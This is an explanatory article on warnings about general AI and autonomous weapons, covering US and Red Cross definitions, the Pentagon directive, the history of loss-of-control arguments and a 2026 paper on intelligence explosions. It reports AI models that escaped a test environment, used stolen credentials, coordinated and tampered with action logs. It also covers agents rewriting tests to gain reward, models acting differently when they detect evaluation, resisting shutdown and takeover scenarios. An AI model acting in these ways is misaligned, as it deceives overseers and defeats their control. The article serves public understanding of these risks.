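# Public warnings about general AI and autonomous weapons: scientists, technologists, tech employees, activists and the Catholic Church

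## What are the warnings about, and who gives them?

Public warnings about artificial intelligence mostly concern general AI and autonomous weapons. General AI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. An autonomous weapon is one that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Scientists have voiced concern about machine intelligence since the early days of computing. More recently, company founders, tech employees, campaigners and the Catholic Church have joined them, some on one subject and some on both.

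General AI and autonomous weapons are different technologies, and a person can consistently fear one without worrying about the other. They are easy to confuse because the same people often speak about both, and because armed robots with minds of their own are common in films.

### Two objects of warning

The worry about general AI is about its abilities. A system that plans, writes software and persuades people better than its makers do might pursue goals they never wanted, and they might no longer be able to correct or stop it. This is called loss of control. Those who expect it usually have superintelligence in mind, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Such a system could do damage without weapons, through computer networks, money and the people willing to work for it.

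An autonomous weapon, on the other hand, needs little intelligence. Take a drone with a camera, an explosive charge and a program that can only recognise one model of armoured vehicle. If the drone itself chooses which vehicle to attack and dives at it, it is an autonomous weapon. According to the *Defense Primer* (2026) from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, American policy categorises these weapons mainly by what the human operator does, and much less by how sophisticated the machine is.

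A researcher who worries about superintelligence may see autonomous weapons as a limited danger, and may even want their own country to have them. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned repeatedly about general AI and is close to this position. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes his view that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", although he refused to let Anthropic's current models power them. A specialist in the law of war may instead consider superintelligence speculative and worry more about drones, which are already a problem.

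The two subjects would overlap if an army put a general-purpose model in charge of a weapon. According to the same Congressional Research Service analysis, the US Defense Department is not publicly known to use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, in autonomous weapons.

### One drone, three arrangements

Most of the disputes over definitions are easier to understand with one example, a small drone with a camera, an onboard computer, a warhead and a radio link to an operator. In each version of the example, the hardware is the same and only the operator's role changes.

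In the simplest arrangement, the operator watches the video, picks out a truck and orders the drone to hit it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, classes this drone as semi-autonomous. The software may search for possible targets, track them, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer the final approach, provided the operator decides which targets to attack. The operator may also choose a "specific target group", such as one particular column of tanks. Choosing only a model of tank does not qualify, because the drone would then select which tanks to attack.

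If the software picks the truck and begins the attack by itself, the drone is an autonomous weapon under the directive, even if an operator watches and can call the attack off. This subtype is called operator-supervised. Many people would say that a human is still in control of such a drone, but it counts as autonomous because the attack goes ahead if the operator looks away for a minute, whereas a drone that needs its operator to choose each target would do nothing.

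The operator's veto also depends on the radio link. The Congressional Research Service notes that military planners want autonomy largely for places where an enemy jams communications. In those places the operator may be unable to send the order to stop, and a drone that carries on after losing its link is no longer supervised.

In the remaining arrangement, the operator launches the drone towards an area with a description of what to attack, and nobody intervenes afterwards. Writers on the subject often label the three arrangements "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop", according to the human's role. The labels can mislead because "on the loop", where the operator can veto an attack, sounds only partly autonomous. The Congressional Research Service contrasts supervised weapons with fully autonomous ones, but the directive's glossary classes both as autonomous.

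In a 2021 position, the International Committee of the Red Cross, the Geneva-based guardian of the law of armed conflict, defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates or launches it, the weapon triggers a strike itself when its sensors detect something that matches a generalised "target profile". The user therefore does not choose the specific target, and may not know what it will be or exactly when and where the strike will happen.

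The Red Cross definition gives the same answers for the drone as the American directive. The version whose operator chooses each truck falls outside the definition. The other two fall inside it, because the Red Cross regards supervision as a safeguard on an autonomous weapon, not as something that changes what kind of weapon it is. The directive excludes mines, while the Red Cross treats a mine as a rudimentary autonomous weapon, set off by whoever comes near. The Pentagon uses its definition to sort weapons for internal approval, while the Red Cross wrote its own to support new international law. States have not agreed on any definition in the talks they have held in Geneva since 2014.

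Neither definition really solves a further problem, which is that the directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous according to how the military intends to use it. A July 2026 article in Just Security, an online journal of national security law, pointed out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and that armed forces field them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". A change of orders may be enough to move such a weapon from one class to the other, and an inspector who took it apart might not be able to tell which class it belonged to.

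### When software proposes the target

The operator who chooses each truck may increasingly get the idea from a decision-support system, which is military software that proposes targets or actions for a person to approve or reject. The software might sift aerial images and intercepted signals in a headquarters far from the drone. The drone remains semi-autonomous because a person approves every strike. The directive does not cover autonomous systems that are not themselves weapon systems, so software that only draws up such proposals may fall outside it entirely.

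It is unclear how much control the approval provides. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reported that critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 described the problem as one of speed. An officer with a few seconds for each proposal, and no independent way to check it, formally chooses every target but in practice has something closer to a veto.

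Some analysts would deal with this by changing the definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill is narrower and would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, who thought this would be a "big change". It would be, because the directive has so far applied only to machines that fire and hasn't covered those that make recommendations.

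### What the American directive requires

Most critics of autonomous weapons use "human control", or often "meaningful human control", to mean that a person must understand, decide on and answer for a use of force. The US government prefers a different phrase, and its Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment".

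The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment in this sense means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A 2018 American government paper calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning depends on the weapon and the setting. Even the drone that nobody can recall after launch could therefore meet the standard. A commander who understands how it behaves, chooses the area and time, and concludes that the attack will be lawful has arguably exercised judgment without ever seeing the truck.

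Human Rights Watch (2023) called the latest revision a missed opportunity to clear up such ambiguities, and the Arms Control Association noted that the Pentagon had again left "appropriate levels" unexplained. The vagueness was probably deliberate. CNAS (2023), a think tank that published an annotated copy of the directive, described the phrase as a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations and noted that it had not changed. There is a fair case for flexibility, since a ship's crew under missile attack has seconds to act and a planner of air strikes may have days. But the vague wording would make it very hard for an outsider to show that any particular weapon had broken the rule.

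The directive sets up an approval procedure for autonomous weapons. It does not ban them, although news reports have often suggested that it does. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official then responsible for the policy, told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. Two of those officials and one other must approve it again before the armed forces field it. Among other things, they check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request further instructions.

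Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. So are supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles, and systems that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to objects. The drone that hunts trucks by itself therefore needs senior approval, whether or not anyone can veto its strikes, but the drone whose operator picks each truck does not. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", and a recent defense act requires that Congress be told of any waiver.

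The directive also binds only one department. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic pointed out that it does not cover the police, border agencies or the CIA, which has been active in American drone operations abroad.

The Pentagon first issued the directive in November 2012 and reissued it on January 25, 2023. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, or by early September, and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS. In August, the 2023 edition was still on the official list, *DoW Issuances*, published by the Department of War (a second name the Defense Department has used since September 2025). The classifications above come from the 2023 text, and a new edition could change them.

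### Who speaks

Five groups give most of the warnings. They differ in what they have seen firsthand and in what they risk by speaking, and both affect how much weight their warnings deserve.

| Group | What it knows at first hand | What it can lose by speaking | Usual instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | How AI methods work and where they fail | Funding, standing among colleagues | Open letter |
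| Founders and executives | What their own systems can do, often before release | Contracts, investors, ground to competitors | Pledge, public statement |
| Tech employees | What a project is for and how it is going | Job, shares, future employment | Petition, resignation, court brief |
| Activists | Harm to civilians from earlier weapons, how treaties come about | Access to officials, donors | Campaign, report, protest |
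| Catholic Church | Life in war zones through its clergy, a long tradition of argument about war | Goodwill of governments and of some of its own members | Encyclical, diplomatic statement |

The rows overlap because some scientists have founded companies and some employees become activists after they resign. An encyclical is a papal letter of high teaching authority. The diplomatic statements come from the Holy See, the central government of the Church, which takes part in international negotiations much as a state does.

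First-hand knowledge makes a warning more credible on some questions than on others. An engineer is well placed to say that a vision system confuses tractors with tanks, but has no special authority on whether a machine should ever be allowed to decide to kill. A bishop, a philosopher or a soldier may have thought harder about that. Self-interest is also difficult to account for, because it does not always discourage warnings. An executive who calls a product dangerously powerful may lose customers, but may also impress them.

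### The grounds of objection

These groups' reasons recur so often that a short list covers nearly all of them. A distinction from ethics helps sort them into objections in principle, which would hold even if the technology worked perfectly, and contingent objections, which better technology or better rules could remove.

- Loss of control: people could no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Contingent.
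- Unreliability: the system misreads what it sees, or breaks down in conditions that nobody tested. Contingent.
- Missing accountability: after an unlawful killing, no commander, programmer or manufacturer clearly answers for it. Contingent in most versions.
- Human dignity: a machine cannot grasp what a death means, so it should not decide on one. In principle.
- Easier resort to war: leaders who risk fewer of their own soldiers may fight more readily. Contingent.
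- Spread to terrorists and despots: the weapons are cheap and their software is easy to copy. Contingent.
- Concentrated power: a ruler with capable machines depends on fewer people, and so on fewer who might refuse an order. Contingent.

The accountability objection is contingent if the complaint is that the law has a gap, because legislators could fill it by naming someone who must answer. Other critics mean that a person must actually have decided on the killing, and that assigning legal blame afterwards can't make up for the lack of one. That version is the dignity objection put in legal terms. The warning about loss of control is also contingent, even when it comes from people who doubt that anyone will ever find a way to control a superintelligence, because they are making a claim about what engineering can achieve, and engineers could prove it wrong.

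The concerns that autonomous weapons would make war easier, spread widely and concentrate power are unusual among the contingent ones, because better technology does not weaken them and may well make them worse. An accurate, cheap and dependable drone is more tempting to a government, and more useful to a terrorist or a dictator, than one that often hits the wrong target. These concerns still count as contingent because rules could remove them, for instance export controls or a requirement that parliament vote before an attack. Whether states would keep such rules is a political question that engineers cannot settle with assurances about error rates.

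The distinction matters when someone replies to a warning. The Congressional Research Service reports that about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons because of what it describes as ethical concerns. It names operational risk, accountability, and compliance with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which obliges fighters to tell combatants from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm. At least as stated, these concerns are all contingent. The American government answered in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. If that is right, it is a serious answer to the charge of unreliability, but it doesn't address the charge about dignity. People who press the dignity charge have to accept the uncomfortable consequence that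 they would forbid the machine even if it killed fewer civilians than soldiers do.

The two kinds of objection can lead to different conclusions as AI improves. Amodei refused on the ground that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" today, so his answer could change once they are. Angelus News' *Pope Leo* (2026) describes an encyclical in which Pope Leo XIV wrote that it is "not permissible" to entrust lethal decisions to artificial systems, an objection that would still apply if the systems made fewer errors.

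## What do scientists fear from general AI?

Scientists who warn about general AI mostly fear loss of control. They argue that AI systems will become more capable than people, that the systems' goals may not match ours, that people may be unable to correct the mismatch once they notice it, and that competition will push developers to go ahead anyway. Mathematicians had published most of this argument by 1965. It has since gained detail and, recently, some evidence, but the biggest change is in who believes it and how soon they expect it to matter.

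### Turing, Wiener and Good

In a 1951 lecture in Manchester called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the British mathematician and computer science pioneer Alan Turing warned that machines might eventually take control. He thought that machines able to learn from experience would soon overtake "our feeble powers". They would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to each other, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Turing made the point almost in passing and did not explain how this would happen, beyond the machines' superior ability. In a BBC talk the same year, he said that even if turning off the power at strategic moments worked, people ought to feel greatly humbled.

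Norbert Wiener, the American founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), explained in *Science* in 1960 how a machine could do harm without malice. A machine pursues the purpose its makers put into it, which may be only "a colorful imitation" of what they wanted. If it also acts faster than they can follow, they may discover the difference too late. This could happen even if the machine is not superintelligent. Wiener liked to illustrate the problem with *The Monkey's Paw*, a horror story in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for the death of their son.

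Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose draughts-playing program Wiener had used as an example, objected in the same journal within months. He argued that a machine "does not possess a will" and that its output, malfunctions aside, is what people put into it. People still make versions of this argument.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the Second World War, added the idea of a feedback loop in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass anybody at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He was hopeful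 at the time, and opened his paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Decades later, according to the writer James Barrat, he suspected that "survival" should have read "extinction". Good also thought the machine would probably arrive before the year 2000.

### From a newspaper article to a research programme

For about fifty years these ideas had little effect on working AI researchers, whose programs struggled with tasks as basic as recognising a cat. In May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote an article about AI in *The Independent*. They said that its short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all". They complained that hardly anyone outside a few small non-profit institutes was studying the question. The article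 added little new argument, but Hawking brought it a huge audience. Russell's involvement made the worry harder for the field to dismiss as an outsider's fantasy, because he had co-written the standard textbook on AI.

An open letter followed in January 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark had co-founded. The signatories asked for research and did not ask anyone to stop anything. An attached document turned the fear into engineering problems: proving that a system meets its specification, checking that the specification was the right one, protecting the system from attackers, and keeping the ability to fix it after it has started running. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who would later share the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, all signed. The letter was easy to sign, since few researchers object to research. (Many of the same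 people signed a separate letter about autonomous weapons that July.)

### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Until 2023, Hinton and Bengio both believed machines smarter than people were a long way off. Hinton had assumed they were 30 to 50 years away or more. He left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely, and said he now expected them in roughly 5 to 20 years, though without much confidence.

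Hinton's reasons were partly technical. He had long supposed that making neural networks more like the brain would improve them, but came to suspect that digital networks were already better at sharing knowledge. Thousands of copies of the same network can each train on different data and then average the changes to their internal connections, so that every copy gains what the others have learnt. People share knowledge more slowly, through speech and writing. Hinton was also struck that language models held far more general knowledge than any person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain. This suggested to him that their learning method might be more efficient than ours.

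Bengio published a more psychological account in August 2023. He had known the arguments for years and had read Russell's book on them, but had not taken them to heart. ChatGPT led him to shorten his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or centuries to between a few years and a couple of decades, and he began to think about the world his children and grandchild would live in. He also admitted that he had probably looked away because researchers want to feel good about their life's work. This unusual admission suggests that experts can dismiss a risk for reasons other than their expert knowledge.

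Bengio signed the pause letter of March 2023, which also came from the Future of Life Institute. Its signatories asked all laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted governments to step in if the laboratories refused. No major laboratory paused. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, while critics complained that it neglected the harms AI was already doing.

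Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at MIT, contacted the first hundred signatories of the letter calling for a six-month pause, interviewed those who were willing to talk, and published the results in June 2023 as *Why They're Worried*. Relatively few of these experts were mainly afraid of human extinction. Many didn't expect the pause to happen, or to achieve much if it did. A good number had signed because the race between OpenAI, Microsoft and Google alarmed them and they wanted somebody to say so. The interviewees may not represent the other 30,000 signatories, but the finding suggests caution about inferring what people believe from their signatures on any such letter.

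In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The comparison in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* shows that company leaders readily signed this statement, which included no restrictions, but few had signed the earlier pause letter, which did. Elon Musk was the best-known exception. By the end of October 2025, none of the company leaders who signed the extinction statement had signed that month's call to prohibit superintelligence.

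The warnings of 2024 were more specific. In May, Hinton, Bengio, Russell and others published a paper in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks. Russell complained in the University of Oxford's press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), that "There are more regulations on sandwich shops than there are on AI companies." Scientists from several countries also proposed a red line that year, under which no AI system should be able to improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Mindermann, McGurk and colleagues (2025) later pointed out that nobody had settled what would count as meaningful approval. By September 2024, Fortune (2024) reported, another group of scientists was warning that loss of human control could come any day and bring catastrophe for all of humanity.

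### The feedback loop with numbers in it

On September 28, 2026, the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that they wrote in a personal capacity. A few days later, Hinton said that the idea was old but that many researchers at the frontier had only recently come to think it might happen soon, according to a Chinese-language report for Wallstreetcn by Dong (2026).

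Chan and colleagues used company data rather than a thought experiment like Good's. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from the low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed there with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

They then estimated how large a workforce full automation would create. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) per day. In one benchmark, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person up to a day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researcher-days of work every day. They allow for a factor of ten either way, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million artificial researchers, compared with the few thousand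 people that leading companies employ. This assumes that systems as good as human experts would cost about as much to run as today's, which might not be true.

Whether such a workforce would produce an explosion depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. The paper's model is simple. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research labour. Quality then improves at the rate

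dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

where λ measures how much extra labour helps and β how steeply new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more or better researchers, so *E* grows in step with *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, every improvement speeds up the next one. If it is smaller, progress peters out. The authors call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or *r*, so the dividing line is *r* = 1.

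Earlier work on three areas of AI research gave central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. With average values of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, nine take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times faster than today, with a year's worth at the present pace taking about five weeks.

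The five-week figure was reported worldwide, usually without its error bars. For two of the three research areas, the range of plausible values for *r* extends well below 1, where no explosion happens. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so they may attribute hardware gains to software. The paper acknowledges these limits and adds that if experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion isn't possible, and that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for one. It makes a good case that governments should find out whether an explosion is coming, but it doesn't show that one is.

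Chan and colleagues name three ways in which an intelligence explosion would raise the risks. First, dangerous abilities could develop faster than society's defences. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines and inject them one person at a time. Second, people could lose control, because if they no longer do the research, they also lose the chance and the skill to spot problems in it. Third, checks on power could fail, since they work only while no state, company or branch of government can vastly out-think the others. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* supports this last worry, arguing that a software-driven explosion would probably begin in the United States and would concentrate power among whoever owns the chips and algorithms.

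GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* recommends that governments require companies to report how far they have automated their research, develop ways to slow or constrain the process, and prepare emergency plans. Its summary states the means more directly, including auditors embedded in the companies and a speed limit on the growth of capabilities. The paper does not call for a halt, and it warns that a badly designed power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except its favourite.

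### The containment failures of summer 2026

Before 2026, warnings about loss of control rested mostly on reasoning and small laboratory demonstrations. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing, including the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system, had escaped. Fortune (2026) reported that they broke out of a sealed test environment, reached the open internet through a previously unknown software flaw, and used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents, copies of the models that worked on tasks by themselves, were supposed to operate in isolation. According to Chan and colleagues, they coordinated over a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

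Olson (2026) reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that by late September OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm.

On October 13 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell, responded with an open letter. They wanted developers to immediately isolate from outside networks any models capable of cyberattacks. They also wanted governments to create an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of failures, which would eventually be public. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, told Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*,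 that the signatories had consulted people in both the AI and security communities. According to passages quoted in CNN Chile's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo*, the failures amounted to irresponsible neglect of standard security practice, and better isolation could have prevented them.

That diagnosis is fairly close to the view of LeCun, the best-known scientist who refused to sign. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (Reuters, 2026) reports that he argues the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and provide little evidence about existential risk. The letter's demands make sense even if he is right, because a company that cannot keep a model inside a test environment has a problem regardless of the model's goals.

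### Christiano's estimate

At the Hinton Lectures, which Hinton hosted in Toronto from November 9 to 11, Paul Christiano said there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He meant a situation in which AI systems are in control and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as putting the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on making AI do what people intend. He previously led that work at OpenAI, where he helped invent the method of training models on human feedback, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

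A week later he gave other figures to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, an interview in which he stressed that he spoke as a private citizen. He said the risk of takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within the same year if nobody slowed down. The earlier coin-flip estimate covers three years and assumes a race at full speed, while the 10% covers one year and allows for developers taking precautions. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he was partly influenced by the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month.

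These are judgements, and other well-informed people make very different ones. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, put the chance that "we all die" at about 50% in Irving (2026), *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. LeCun has said that an asteroid is more likely than AI to wipe out humanity. When specialists' estimates differ by a factor of thousands, identifying which step of the argument they disagree about is more useful than averaging their numbers.

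### Will AI become more capable than people?

The case for expecting it is based on trends. Chan and colleagues note that in 2023 the best systems could complete only research tasks that took seconds, and that they can now complete tasks that take human experts hours to days. If the trend continues, they could complete projects of several months by mid-2028, though this extrapolation is tentative.

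Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has long objected that such trends measure the wrong thing. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she argued that success at narrow tasks is not a first step towards general intelligence, and that words such as "understand" and "learn" overstate what machines do. A system may do very well on a reading comprehension test without understanding much of the text. She and LeCun argued the sceptical side against Bengio and Tegmark in a public debate in Toronto in 2023. The stronger versions of the objection have since become harder to defend, because a single model now writes software, proves theorems and finds security flaws, and it is difficult to maintain that these are all narrow tasks.

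Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a better version of this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended tasks, where it has not. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Chan and colleagues cite an AI-written paper that passed peer review, but only at a workshop, and they concede that workshops can have laxer standards.

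People can therefore look at the same AI-assisted laboratory and disagree about whether they are seeing the beginning of Good's loop or, as CSET's *When AI Builds AI* puts it, something more like spreadsheets replacing paper. The usual reply to Kapoor and colleagues is that AI research has many checkable results, such as whether a model trains faster, so much of it could be automated before automation requires good judgment about which questions to study. How much depends on whether the remaining tasks delay all the others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model in which automating research can offset diminishing returns, but there is very little data on which tasks will be hard to automate or for how long.

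Kapoor and colleagues have a further objection, which would hold even if AI did everything better than people. They argue that being clever is different from having power over the world, and that new technology changes society only as fast as people and organisations change, which is slowly in hospitals, courts and ministries. Narayanan and Kapoor had set out this view in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they rejected treating AI as something like a separate species. The view is persuasive as a forecast of the economy but less reassuring about loss of control, because an AI could break into a computer whose owner had never adopted it. Kapoor and colleagues would answer that this is why they want society to be more resilient, with defences that work whether or not any particular model is safe.

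### Why would its goals differ from ours?

Wiener worried about makers who state the wrong purpose, while today's developers do not really state one. They give a model tasks, reward it when the results score well, and hope it learns to do the job properly, but it may learn to get the score instead. For example, an agent rewarded when its program passes a set of tests gets the same reward whether it improves the program or quietly rewrites the tests. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports Christiano's concern that models are learning to game the grading instead of helping people.

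A wrong goal is more dangerous if it leads an AI to pursue other goals too. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that very different goals lead to similar intermediate ones, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea a few years later under the name instrumental convergence. More money, more computing power and no interruptions help with almost any project. Russell's example is a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee when it's off.

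LeCun rejects this picture. He argues that humans seek dominance because they evolved as social primates, and that this desire has little to do with intelligence. The smartest people, he says, are seldom the ones who most want to be in charge. In his view, machines will have whatever drives engineers give them, and engineers can build in limits. Mitchell objects that it is incoherent to imagine a machine smart enough to outwit humanity but unable to recognize that we didn't mean our instruction literally.

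Both objections are stronger against films than against Russell's robot. The robot has no wish to dominate anyone, but staying switched on is useful to it. And a system can understand what its makers meant and still pursue something else, much as a tax lawyer can know what the legislature intended and still work around it. LeCun's engineered limits would answer the argument if anyone could specify them well enough, which is the difficulty Wiener raised.

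The Hugging Face break-in offers some support to both sides. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* treats it as evidence of misalignment, meaning goals that diverge from what people want, and notes that evaluators had already found GPT-5.6 Sol especially prone to cheating. LeCun's explanation of engineering failure is incomplete, because a weak test environment explains how the agents got out but not why they tried. However, OpenAI had asked these agents to solve hacking problems, so they were doing the kind of work they had been given, though with more reach than anyone intended. Showing that they had lasting aims of their own would take much more evidence.

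### Why not correct it or switch it off?

Engineers usually make technology safe by finding faults and fixing them. LeCun often compares AI to the jet engine, which engineers had to build before they could make it reliable. On this view, superintelligence will not appear suddenly, and developers will see weaker systems misbehave, learn from it, and decline to build what they cannot make safe.

Christiano told a Toronto audience that AI systems can detect when they are being tested, and that they already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to want (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A good result might therefore mean either that the model is safe or that it recognised the test. Chan and colleagues add that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee, and that nobody has found a reliable way to have these systems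 supervise each other.

Cutting the power, as Turing suggested, is harder if a model has copied itself to other people's computers, because there is no single plug to pull. Even if it hasn't, somebody has to decide to shut it down. Christiano pointed out that a capable system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting aims against each other. A government trying to shut it down might look to the public as if it were abusing its power. Christiano also thinks AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, in which case the lessons from weaker systems may come too late to use.

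Evidence could probably shift opinion more on this step than on the other three. A reliable way to test a model's real goals would ease much of the worry. According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano thinks no single existing approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will work out a solution during the intelligence explosion, which is risky to rely on.

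### Why would anyone build it anyway?

Self-interest might make companies and governments cautious, since companies don't want products that escape and attack their business partners, and governments don't want to be overthrown. There are some signs of this caution. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety measures in September 2026, and the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems.

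Christiano says each developer reasons that if it doesn't build the next model, someone else will, which produces a "race to the bottom". A company that slows down takes the loss itself, while everyone shares the benefit. The White House accord is voluntary and has no formal enforcement mechanism. Some of Struckman and Kupiec's interviewees gave the same explanation for the race in 2023, when far less money was at stake.

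Christiano also told Patel that developers cannot currently stop thieves from taking their models or methods. If American companies stopped because their systems were getting out of hand, a rival country with a stolen copy could carry on, and Washington would have to choose between continuing development it thought dangerous and falling behind. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms now, until they have fixed their security, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. He admits that few share this view. But he apparently doesn't think the race is inevitable, since he told Patel that a pause would be reasonably likely to happen if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to one.

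Kapoor and colleagues doubt that slowing down is the right aim. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever the leading companies do, and would rather make society able to withstand them. Although they disagree on policy, they accept much of what Christiano says about competition.

The argument depends on every step, which limits how confident anyone should be in its conclusion. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split a similar argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true: 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Although most of these are fairly high, multiplying them gives about 5%. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to a few of the premises change the result a lot, which may explain some of the gap between LeCun and Irving. Someone can also doubt each step and still arrive at a risk that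 nobody would accept when boarding an aeroplane.

### What AI researchers as a group believe

Letters attract people who are already worried, and surveys are supposed to correct for that. The largest survey that asked about extinction is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues. In October 2023 they wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and offered payment for an answer. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of about 15%. That is respectable for a survey of busy people, but the 85% who didn't respond may well worry less than those who did, or possibly more.

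Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median estimate was 5% when the question was about AI causing extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, and 10% when the question was about this happening because people could not control the AI. The second figure should not be higher, since loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two versions, so no one contradicted themselves, but mentioning a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine.

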